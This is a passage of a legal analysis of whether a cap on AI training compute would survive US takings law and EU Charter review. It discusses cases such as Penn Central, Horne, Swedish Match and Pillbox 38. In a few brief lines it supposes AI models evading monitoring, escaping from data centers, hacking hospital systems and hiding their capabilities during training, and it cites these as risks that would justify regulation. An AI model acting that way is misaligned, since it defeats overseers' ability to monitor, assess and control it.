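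Many developers rent their computing power, so a cap would leave them with leases they could no longer use as they intended. The Supreme Court refused compensation for a similar loss in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A cap would likewise frustrate a lease without giving it to anyone else.

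### Confiscation and regulation

The government almost always has to pay when it takes property for itself or gives it to someone else, however good its reasons. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a program that tried to keep raisin prices up by making growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the rule protects movable goods as well as land. It accepted that a limit on how many raisins growers could sell might have cost them just as much without being a taking.

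A FLOP cap resembles the limit on sales. The developer keeps its chips and can use them for anything except a training run above the cap, and the government gets no computing power.

Senator Sanders has proposed a different measure, much closer to the raisin program. In a New York Times article, he suggested that the federal government take 50 percent of the stock of the major AI companies because they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. Law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that this would plainly be a taking. Sanders calls it a one-time tax, but Somin replies that, by that reasoning, the government could take someone's house and call that a tax too. He also stresses that the plan aims to give the government control of the companies, which an ordinary tax does not do.

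Sanders's supporters could answer that courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. That would be a strong defense of a tax payable in money, but a demand for specific property is hard to defend after *Horne*. Somin accepts that there are legitimate arguments for restricting some dangerous uses of AI. A training cap applies before anyone uses the model, but it is still a restriction, and the owners keep their company.

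Enforcing a cap could involve a small taking. New York once made landlords accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is a taking even if it covers only a few square feet. The government would therefore owe compensation if Congress had government-owned monitoring devices placed inside data centers, though probably not much, since New York later set the standard payment for the cable equipment at $1. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring data center owners to buy and install the monitors themselves, as landlords do with smoke detectors.

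Inspections are easier to defend. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said that ordinary health and safety inspections are generally not takings, and periodic checks of a developer's training records should qualify. Evaluators who worked inside a company permanently, as the SAFE AI draft proposes, would be more like the organizers. Congress could strengthen its position by making the evaluators' access a condition of a license to train.

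### A total loss of value

The government may also have to pay when a regulation leaves property with its owner but destroys all its economic value. In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the state must pay for a total loss unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the owner's intended use.

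The Supreme Court's example of the nuisance exception is a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order its removal without paying, because the owner never had a right to endanger the neighbors that way. A government lawyer would compare a very large training run to that plant. But to use the exception, the government would have to show that existing law already treated such a run as a nuisance, and a finding by Congress that the run was dangerous would not be enough.

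The government would rarely need the exception, because few developers could show a total loss. A data center could still run existing models and train smaller ones. The total-loss rule also may not apply to chips or model weights. The Court observed in *Lucas* that owners of movable goods should know that new regulation might make those goods worthless, because states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce.

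Lower-court judges have disagreed about that limit. In *Philip Morris*, as Musser recounts, one judge in the majority thought publishing a secret tobacco formula destroyed the whole property right, so Massachusetts had to pay. The other thought the total-loss rule covered only land, but ruled against the state under the more flexible test courts use for partial losses.

### The Penn Central test

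That test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled that the city owed nothing. It told courts to consider:

- how much economic harm the rule does to the owner;
- how far the rule interferes with expectations on which the owner reasonably invested;
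- the character of the government's action.

The Court gave no formula for combining these factors, which makes individual cases hard to predict. The railroad company lost mainly because it could keep using the station as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return. It could also transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

Musser finds the meaning of "character" often mysterious, but the Court in *Penn Central* said that a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a public program "adjusting the benefits and burdens of economic life". The federal example cap is such a program, since it applies to anyone who wants to train above the limit and transfers nothing to the government.

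Developers could reasonably reply that a cap would protect everyone at the expense of perhaps a dozen companies. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court explained that the Takings Clause stops the government from making a few people bear costs that the public as a whole should bear. The government would answer that the companies create the danger, so it is fair to make them pay to avoid it. Courts have generally accepted that answer for factories and mines, but judges who doubted the danger would find it less persuasive for AI training.

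### Earlier bans and pauses

American legislatures have often outlawed a business without paying its owners. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, and the state banned the manufacture of alcohol a few years later. The brewery had been worth $10,000 for making beer and was worth at most $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a ban on a use that the legislature considers harmful does not appropriate the property. *Lucas* later narrowed that principle for bans that leave property with no value, but the principle still helps the government defend a ban that leaves some.

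*Andrus v. Allard*, the decision about future profits, concerned traders in Native American artifacts decorated with eagle feathers. Federal law banned the sale of such feathers, even those obtained before the ban. The traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. The Court found no taking, even though the law had ended the most profitable use of the traders' stock. A developer under a cap would usually keep more than the traders did, since it could still sell the use of its chips.

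The closest historical parallel may be a wartime order that closed most American gold mines from 1942 to 1945. The government wanted to free miners and equipment for copper and other metals it needed more. Like a cap, the order stopped a lawful industry from using its own equipment for its main purpose. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. But the Court relied heavily on the needs of war, so a peacetime cap could not count on the same result.

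The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a new plan. Landowners argued that they had lost every use of their lots during that time and that *Lucas* entitled them to payment. Six justices disagreed, saying that courts must consider the property over its whole life and that land recovers its value when a ban ends. A temporary ban could still be a taking under *Penn Central*, and the Court suggested viewing any ban longer than a year with special skepticism.

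If the federal example cap took effect on January 1, 2027, it would last 36 months. Developers would point out that land around Lake Tahoe is as useful after three years as before, whereas AI chips may be nearly obsolete. A cluster with a useful life of five years would spend three of them under the cap. The difference is real, but the Tahoe landowners could build nothing, while a developer could use every chip throughout the pause for smaller training runs or for serving customers.

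The data center moratorium that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would be more exposed to a takings claim, because it has no end date. If Congress never passed the laws needed to end it, a court might eventually treat it as permanent. But most owners of empty land could still build something else there, so even a permanent ban would seldom make the land worthless.

### A data center that loses 30 percent

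Suppose a developer owns a data center worth $40 billion (the figures here are invented). Under the cap, buyers assume it can only run existing models, so its value falls to $28 billion, a loss of $12 billion, or 30 percent. The loss under the federal example cap would probably be smaller, because that cap still allows training runs up to 10^27 FLOP and ends in 2029.

Two land-use cases show how large a loss an owner may have to bear. In *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), a suburb of Cleveland zoned land for housing although its owner had hoped to sell it for factories. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles banned brickmaking in a district where a man already owned a brickyard and the clay beneath it. The Supreme Court upheld both rules without requiring compensation.

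| Property | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data center | $40 billion | $28 billion | 30% |
| Land in *Euclid* | $10,000 an acre | $2,500 an acre | 75% |
| Brickyard in *Hadacheck* | $800,000 | $60,000 | 92.5% |

A loss like the one in *Euclid* would leave the data center worth $10 billion, and a loss like the one in *Hadacheck* would leave it worth $3 billion. Both decisions predate the modern test, and the property values in them came from the owners. But the Court cited both cases in *Penn Central* to show that a fall in value alone does not prove a taking. In *Colony Cove Properties v. City of Carson* (2018), the Ninth Circuit repeated another court's observation that it knew of no taking in which the owner had lost less than half the property's value. A claim based on a 30 percent loss would almost certainly fail.

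The developer might try to show a larger percentage loss by counting only part of the site. If the whole $12 billion loss fell on a training cluster worth $15 billion, the cluster would have lost 80 percent of its value. *Penn Central* mostly rules out this argument, because courts consider the property as a whole. The railroad company could not treat the air above Grand Central as a separate property that it had lost completely.

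The owner of a remote data center built only for training, with network connections too slow to serve customers, would have a better claim. If the site's value fell from $40 billion to $2 billion, the owner would have lost 95 percent, which is still not a total loss. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a landowner who claimed to have lost about 94 percent could not use the rule in *Lucas*, because he could still build a house on part of his land. The data center's owner could probably also sell the chips or move them to a better-connected site, so $2 billion may be too low. But a proven loss of 95 percent would give the owner a serious claim under *Penn Central*, though the outcome would depend on the other factors in that test.

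The date of the investment matters too. A company that spent its $40 billion before anyone proposed a cap had more reason to expect it could train freely than one that started building after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. The later investor could still sue, because under *Palazzolo*, buying property after a restriction exists does not automatically defeat a claim.

Early investment would not be enough to entitle a developer to compensation. In *Monsanto*, a company had given pesticide data to the government over many years. The Supreme Court found that the government might owe compensation only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute guaranteed secrecy. In the other years, the company could only hope for secrecy, in an industry that the public and the government had long watched closely. No statute guarantees developers the right to train at any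 scale. AI has a much shorter history of regulation than pesticides, which helps early investors, but the industry's own leaders have warned about its dangers for years. A developer that had built a data center under a federal license for training runs of up to 10^28 FLOP would have a far stronger case if Congress then lowered the limit.

Congress could also reduce the harm to early investors by letting them finish runs already under way. Otherwise, the developer with a planned run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would have to stop five-sixths of the way through. Training programs save copies of the model as they go, so the developer would still have a usable model.

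The Takings Clause also binds states, but both versions of the state example cap would be easier to defend than the federal one. Under version (a), a developer could move its chips to another state. Under version (b), it would lose customers in one state, but the model would keep most of its value elsewhere.

### Destroying existing weights

Unlike the example caps, the Sanders–Casar bill would apply to models that already exist, because it would forbid anyone to possess a system with one of its "precursor" traits. A company whose current model had such a trait might have to delete the weights, which could have cost billions of dollars to produce.

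An order to delete every copy of an existing model would give a developer its strongest takings claim, because the loss would be complete and a limit on training could prevent it from ever making the model again. If the government took a copy for its own use, *Horne* would almost certainly require it to pay. A deletion order is different because nobody acquires the property.

The government would rely on cases about dangerous goods. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court required no compensation for the trees, because the state could choose to save the more valuable crop. Maryland banned bump stocks, which make a rifle fire faster, and the ban covered those that people already owned. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a divided appeals court found no taking, partly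 because the law did not make owners hand the devices to the government or anyone else.

The government is also less likely to owe compensation when it destroys property in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila facilities the army had blown up as Japanese troops approached. The government would be similarly justified in destroying a model that was breaking into hospitals' computer systems. *Caltex* would not fit a model that might become dangerous in a few years, and the company could reasonably ask why the government had not ordered it to stop using the weights rather than destroying them.

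Requiring storage would be cheaper for Congress. A company could keep the weights on disconnected, sealed machines until the end of 2029, much as the traders in *Andrus* kept their eagle feathers. The weights would lose value as newer methods made them outdated, but the company could still use or sell them later.

A cap could require developers to destroy any model trained above the limit after the cap took effect, with little risk of a successful takings claim, because they would have broken the law to produce the weights. Governments can confiscate property used in a crime without paying for it, and the Federal Trade Commission has already required companies to delete models as a remedy for misusing data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photographs.

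### The Hill County suit

The 2026 takings dispute most like a cap on AI training was about a data center. In May, the commissioners of rural Hill County, Texas, voted 3 to 2 to stop new data center construction in unincorporated areas for a year. RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres there, sued in federal court on May 27 and asked for $100 million.

The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026) explains that the company pleaded both a total loss and a *Penn Central* taking, claiming that the moratorium had made its purchase rights worthless. The company also argued that Texas counties have only the powers the state gives them, and that the state never gave them power to stop development. The National Law Review considers this probably the stronger argument. Because it does not involve takings, a court that accepted it would strike down the moratorium without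 deciding what a valid one would cost.

No court appears to have ruled on the takings claims against the county. On June 4, eight days after the suit, the commissioners unanimously replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026). The county judge, who heads the local government, said the checklist was on firmer legal ground. He still thought the moratorium had been worthwhile, because some of the less desirable projects had left.

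Under *Tahoe-Sierra*, a claim based on a pause of a few weeks would be weak even if the company had lost every use of the land. RCM Hill's best argument was that the moratorium threatened its ability to meet state electricity regulators' standards for applicants seeking to connect to the grid. If the company had lost its chance to apply, even a short pause could have done lasting damage to the project. The case also shows that a company can get what it wants from a claim without winning in court, though a $100 million demand that can frighten a rural county would put little pressure on Congress.

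In a similar suit, the developer DC BLOX challenged Nashville's six-month moratorium on data center permits. A federal court largely dismissed the case in October 2026, as Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The judge found the company inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, but left it free to sue again. The moratorium has since expired. A developer challenging a cap would need to be clearer about whether its property interest was in land, a permit, a contract or the chips themselves.

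WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026) predicts that takings claims against data center laws will succeed only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outright ban on existing data centers. The federal example cap would be much less severe than such a ban.

### Disclosure of training data

A cap could lead to a different takings claim if it made developers reveal how they train their models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data, the number of data points and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague.

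The takings argument has some force because publishing a trade secret destroys it, and a developer that obeyed the law could not recover what it had lost. Musser adds that AI companies depend heavily on secrecy, and that even general information about how a company collects data could help someone plant harmful material for the company to collect.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had not identified any secret the law would make it reveal. According to PPC Land's account of the ruling, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that differences between companies' datasets matter commercially but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. The ruling therefore leaves open whether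 a law requiring more detailed disclosure would be a taking.

xAI came closer on speech. Bernal reasoned that a law making companies speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny, but that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people choose between AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which was not enough for an order blocking the law. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, noting that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

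xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remained in force. In a separate case that month, the same court let California require companies to report some greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked other climate disclosures (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The judges in xAI's case could similarly treat some of the 12 topics differently from others.

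The federal example cap doesn't require anyone to publish anything, but enforcing it would probably require reports on computation and perhaps on training methods. Congress could protect developers' secrets by having them send those reports to an agency that must keep them confidential. That would also avoid Bernal's reason for starting from strict scrutiny, which applied to statements made directly to the public. If Congress wanted the option to publish some of the information later, it should say so in the statute, because the company's claim in *Monsanto* rested on the promise of secrecy.

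## A cap under European Union law

The EU example cap sets the same limit of 10^27 FLOP for training runs in the European Union, through a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. A developer could challenge it under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has been binding since 2009, or under the treaties, which limit the subjects on which the Union may legislate. The Court of Justice of the European Union would make the final ruling on either challenge.

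A US court chooses a level of scrutiny before it examines the government's reasons. The Court of Justice applies one test, proportionality, to almost any limit on a right. How strictly it applies the test depends on the right and how serious the interference is, and it is usually lenient with business regulation.

### The freedom to conduct a business

Article 16 of the Charter recognizes a freedom to conduct a business, but only in line with EU law and each member state's own laws and practices. The US Constitution has no close equivalent, so a European developer can argue directly that a cap restricts its freedom to conduct a business, while an American developer has to present that objection as a claim about speech or property.

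The last part of Article 16 weakens the right considerably. The first full draft, in July 2000, recognized the freedom without qualification. Some drafters objected to an unconditional right and added the reference to existing law that September. The Court of Justice has since relied on those words to let governments intervene in business more freely than in other areas of life.

It did so most recently in a case about Facebook's owner, Meta. Italy lets newspaper publishers seek payment from online platforms that use their articles. The platforms must negotiate, hand over the data needed to calculate a fair price, and keep the articles as visible as before during the talks. Meta asked an Italian court to annul a regulator's decision applying these rules, and that court asked the Court of Justice for guidance (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, 2026).

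The Court of Justice said in Case C‑797/23 (2026) that any measure with a "sufficiently direct and significant effect" on the freedom to carry on a trade limits the right in Article 16. The Italian rules limited that right, but the Court found that EU law allows them if publishers can still refuse permission or give it free of charge, platforms pay only for articles they use, and the duties and fines are proportionate. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes that the Court gave weight to the publishers' weak bargaining position and did not consider a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover clearly excessive.

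A training cap would limit the same freedom. In *Lidl v Freistaat Sachsen* (2016), the Court said that Article 16 protects a company's freedom to use the economic, technical and financial resources available to it. A developer would lose some of that freedom if it could not use its 100,000 chips for a training run it had planned. The dispute would be about whether the Union can justify the limit.

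### The test in Article 52(1)

Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limit on a right if it meets four conditions:

1. A law provides for the limit.
2. The limit respects the essence of the right.
3. It genuinely serves an aim of general interest that the Union recognizes, or protects other people's rights.
4. It is proportionate.

Proportionality has three parts. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no equally effective measure would restrict the right less. And its disadvantages must not be excessive compared with the aim.

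*Sky Österreich* (2013) shows how the test works when a business loses. Sky had paid for the exclusive right to show Europa League soccer in Austria. An EU directive required Sky to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programs and limited its fee to the extra cost of providing access, which in this case was nothing. The Court found that Sky kept the essence of its freedom, because it could still broadcast the matches or sell the rights. Letting Sky charge a market price would have restricted it less but would also have been less effective, because some broadcasters might then have been unable to report on the matches. The Court therefore upheld the directive.

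Lidl lost more easily when it challenged an EU regulation that required the price of packaged fresh poultry to appear on the package. The supermarket chain preferred to show the price on the shelf. The Court accepted that the rule interfered with the company's freedom, but upheld it because Lidl could still sell the poultry and the label helped customers compare prices.

The developers' lawyers would answer that a duty to share 90 seconds of soccer footage or attach a label is trivial compared with a ban on a company's most important project. They would cite the cases that businesses have won.

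### When businesses have won

A Belgian court ordered the internet provider Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing music illegally. Scarlet would have had to filter all its customers' traffic, at its own expense and for an unlimited time. In *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011), the Court of Justice called this a serious infringement of Scarlet's freedom to conduct its business and held that EU law did not allow it. Three months later, in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), it rejected a similar order against a social network.

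The example cap does not require a developer to build anything, and it expires at the end of 2029. The filtering orders also threatened the customers' privacy and their freedom to receive information, which made it harder for SABAM, the music rights society, to justify them. A cap enforced by constant surveillance of everything that runs in a data center would come closer to *Scarlet* than one enforced through reports on the total computation used in large runs.

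*Alemo-Herron v Parkwood Leisure* (2013) contains the most promising language for developers. A London council had transferred its leisure services to a private company, and the workers' contracts tied their pay to agreements that local authorities negotiated with unions. Another company later took over the business but could not take part in those negotiations. The Court held that binding it to every later agreement could damage the very essence of its freedom to conduct a business, because it could not negotiate one of its main costs.

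Courts have not extended that reasoning to every decision that a company considers vital, though developers would benefit if they did. In *INTERZERO* (2025), the Court of Justice considered a Slovenian law that gave one nonprofit organization a monopoly over schemes through which producers pay for the collection and treatment of waste from their products. The law canceled the permits of the companies already doing this work and ended their contracts. The Court still found the essence of Article 16 intact because those companies could carry on other business. If a government can abolish a company's existing line of work without impairing the essence of the right, a limit on the size of training runs almost certainly does not impair it either.

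The Greek cement company in *AGET Iraklis* (2016) won on a different ground. Greek law let officials block mass layoffs after considering the state of the labor market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The Court accepted that a government may supervise mass layoffs, but found these criteria so general that employers could not tell when an official would object and judges could not properly review a refusal.

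A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP avoids that problem. If the Union replaced the cap with a license, however, *AGET Iraklis* would become the developers' best precedent. An EU agency could require a developer to prove that it can secure its weights and shut down the run, but a power to refuse a license whenever a model might harm "the European economy" would probably fail.

In *Winter is Coming*, Inês Neves and Rita Ferreira Gomes (2023) argue that courts should take business freedom more seriously in this field. They object to treating it as an inferior right and warn that efforts to reduce AI's risks could stifle AI's benefits. They also accept that the right has limits and that proportionality should set them. Their argument supports requiring good evidence for a cap, but developers' claims would still face the same proportionality test.

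### How much discretion lawmakers get

The Union should meet the first three conditions with little trouble. The regulation itself would state the limit. Developers could still train models up to 10^27 FLOP and sell them, so the developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP would have to cut it by a sixth but could stay in business. No court would reject the aim of protecting people's lives.

When the Court reviews proportionality, it gives lawmakers broad discretion over political, economic and scientific judgments. It asks whether their choice was manifestly inappropriate, not whether it was the best available. Under this test, the Court has upheld even a ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip.

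The Union bans the sale of snus everywhere except Sweden, which obtained an exemption when it joined. Swedish Match, a manufacturer, challenged the ban and lost in 2004. It tried again after the Union renewed the ban in 2014, arguing that newer research showed snus to be less harmful than cigarettes, which remain legal. In *Swedish Match v Secretary of State for Health* (2018), the Court upheld the ban again because snus was still harmful and addictive, it appealed to young people, and its sales could grow considerably if the ban ended. The Court also allowed lawmakers to treat a product new to most of the market more strictly than an established one.

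The company had proposed warning labels and a minimum age for buyers. The Court answered that these measures would let a harmful product become established on the market, so they would not prevent the harm as well as a ban. The Union could use the same reasoning about large models, because rules about the use of a dangerous model may come too late once it exists.

*Pillbox 38* (2016) is a closer analogy to a FLOP limit because it concerned a numerical limit. EU law limits e-cigarette liquid to 20 milligrams of nicotine per milliliter, restricts the size of tanks and refill bottles, and requires manufacturers to notify the authorities six months before selling a new product. A British retailer objected that e-cigarettes were probably safer than ordinary cigarettes and that nobody had proved they did serious harm. The Court upheld the rules. It accepted the 20-milligram limit because liquid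 of that strength delivers about as much nicotine as a cigarette, and it found that the rules left the essence of Article 16 intact because companies could still make and sell compliant products.

The Union had an explanation for the nicotine limit. For a cap on AI training, it would not have to prove that danger begins at exactly 10^27 FLOP, but it should be able to explain why it did not choose 10^26 or 10^28.

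### The precautionary principle

In both cases the Court relied on the precautionary principle. Lawmakers may act before the science is settled if studies leave the existence or size of a risk uncertain but the harm would be real if the risk materialized. US law has nothing quite like this principle, although an American court may also defer to a legislature's reasonable prediction.

Lawmakers who rely on the principle still need evidence. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court reviewed a limit on MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. The limit was 6 milligrams of manganese per liter of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. The manufacturer said the science did not support it. The Court replied that lawmakers must first identify the possible harm and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. It found that they had done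 so and that the remaining uncertainty justified the limit.

Lawmakers may even disagree with their own experts. The Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed, because it feared that resistant bacteria could spread to people. Its scientific committee had seen no immediate risk, but in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Union's lower court upheld the ban. The court said that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, but that the institutions may depart from an expert opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

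The hardest part of defending a training cap would be showing that loss of control is more than a hypothesis. Tests in which models evade monitoring or break into computer networks would help, as would evidence that these abilities increase with training compute. Disagreement among AI researchers would not defeat the cap, since the precautionary principle applies when experts disagree. Skipping the assessment and relying only on philosophical arguments about superintelligence would be much riskier for the Union.

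The end date also helps. In *Vodafone* (2010), the Court upheld EU limits on mobile roaming prices partly because they were temporary. A cap that ended in 2029, with a scientific review before any extension, would look like a response to uncertainty rather than a permanent judgment against large models.

The Court is stricter when a law intrudes deeply on personal rights. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a whole directive that made phone and internet companies store data about nearly everyone's communications. A developer could seek this stricter review by invoking freedom of expression under Article 11, but the Court would probably treat a limit on training computation as an economic rule, because the limit does not depend on the content of a model's output.

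### Whether the cap would do any good

Suitability is a bigger problem for the EU example cap than the Court's leniency suggests, because the Court requires a law to pursue its aim consistently and systematically. The cap forbids a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in Finland but lets a company do the same run in Texas and sell the model in Finland.

If eight developers plan training runs above the cap, and the only one planning to train in the Union moves its run to the United States, all eight models are still trained and Europeans can use all of them. The cap then prevents only dangers that depend on where training happens, such as the theft of weights from a European data center or a model escaping from one.

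The Union could reply that it has to start with the territory it controls, and that a limit in Europe might encourage other governments to adopt one. Courts do not usually reject a safety law because other countries are less careful. But the Union would be choosing to keep its market open to foreign models, and challengers would ask why lawmakers who considered these models too dangerous to train still allowed their sale.

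A better draft would also forbid companies to offer in the Union any model trained above the limit, wherever it was trained, as version (b) of the state example cap does in the United States. That would restrict business more but be easier to defend, because the law would treat the same danger the same way.

### The AI Act as a milder measure

Challengers would argue that the Union already has a less restrictive way to deal with dangerous models. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them, report incidents, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. Challengers would add that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so these duties apply during training as well as just before release.

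This objection succeeds only if the duties would work as well as a cap. The Union could answer that developers do much of the testing themselves, that they can learn what a model can do only after training has begun, and that by then the model may be able to hide its capabilities. It could also point out that Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

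The Union could close that gap without a cap by extending the existing duties to unreleased models, so the gap is a weaker argument for a cap than it may seem. The strongest of the milder alternatives is therefore an improved AI Act, perhaps with inspections during training and a power to stop a run that produces alarming results. After *Swedish Match*, the Union would not have to prove that this alternative was inadequate, but it would need to explain why it thought so and should be able to show that it had considered it. It could do this in the impact assessment, a study that the Commission normally publishes with a major proposal.

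Lawmakers took a narrower approach when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system was not designed for this purpose, its provider breaks the law only when such material is a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate. The preamble describes the bans as justified limits on expression and business because they are "closely tailored", and adds that they should not stop developers from building the underlying technical capabilities.

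Challengers would quote that passage to argue that the Union can prohibit a harmful result without restricting development. That argument holds for abusive images, which do no harm until somebody makes one, but not for the danger a training cap is meant to address, which is that a system might cause harm before its release.

The EU example cap would probably survive a challenge under Article 16 if the Union prepared it with a serious risk assessment. The mismatch between training in Europe and selling in Europe is the most likely reason a court would strike it down.

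### Property and scientific freedom

Under Article 17 of the Charter, an owner whose property the state takes is entitled to fair compensation. The state may also regulate how owners use their property as far as the general interest requires, and owners then have no automatic right to payment. A developer under a cap keeps its chips and existing models, so the cap would count as regulation of use.

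A developer also could not claim its expected sales as property. In the first snus case, in 2004, the Court said that market share is only a momentary economic position, whereas Article 17 protects an established legal right. In *Sky Österreich*, Sky had bought its soccer rights after the Union created the rule on news extracts, so it had never acquired a right free of that rule. A company that built a training cluster after the Union adopted a cap would be in the same position.

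Companies that invested earlier have a better argument. In *INTERZERO*, the Court required Slovenia to avoid placing an excessive burden on the businesses it displaced, in particular by giving them enough time to adapt or reasonable compensation. The Union should therefore let developers finish training runs already under way, or delay the start of the cap. Without a transition period, the cap itself could be unlawful in Europe, whereas American law would normally leave it in force and let the owner sue for money.

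Article 13 requires that scientific research be free of constraint and that the state respect academic freedom. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the Court found that Hungary had violated this article with rules on foreign universities that drove most of Central European University out of Budapest. The judgment shows that the right protects institutions as well as individual researchers.

A university could argue that a cap violates Article 13 by stopping it from studying very large models. Article 13 is subject to the same test in Article 52(1), however, and governments already restrict research on dangerous pathogens and human embryos. Scientists could still publish, study existing models and train new ones up to 10^27 FLOP, which is more than almost any university could afford. An exemption for public research would answer most of the scientists' objections, but it would also allow the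 training runs that lawmakers considered dangerous, so the Union would have to attach conditions on security and oversight.

### What the AI Act does at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act already has a compute threshold, which people sometimes mistake for a limit. In the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. If the rebuttal fails, the developer must carry out extra duties but may continue training.

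| Training run | AI Act | With the EU example cap as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No presumption of systemic risk | Lawful |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; extra duties | Lawful, with the same duties |
| 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; extra duties | Unlawful in the Union |

The two rules also cover different companies. According to the European Commission, the Act's rules on models apply to any provider that places a model on the Union market, even if the provider is based elsewhere. Whether the example cap applies depends only on where the training happens.

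Under Article 51, the Commission must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It does this through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission could not use that power to turn the threshold into a ceiling, because Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets it change only the non-essential parts of a law. Replacing a duty to report with a ban on training would be an essential change, so the Parliament and the Council would have to make it themselves.

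The Commission's power over dangerous models is stronger. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

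A recall takes a model off the market after a company has trained it, and it applies to one provider at a time. It does not stop the company from starting a larger training run. The Commission could perhaps demand safeguards during development to reduce a known risk, but using individual requests to impose the same compute limit on every developer would require a very strained reading of Article 93.

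The 2026 amendments changed neither article. The Digital Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and is now in force. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to inspect and fine, but it did not limit how much computation anyone may use.

### Whether the Union has the power

The Union can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and no treaty article mentions AI. The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus rest mainly or entirely on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the Parliament and the Council harmonize national laws to make the internal market work. The internal market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital can move freely between member states. A cap would probably need the same legal basis, and it is most vulnerable to challenge on this point.

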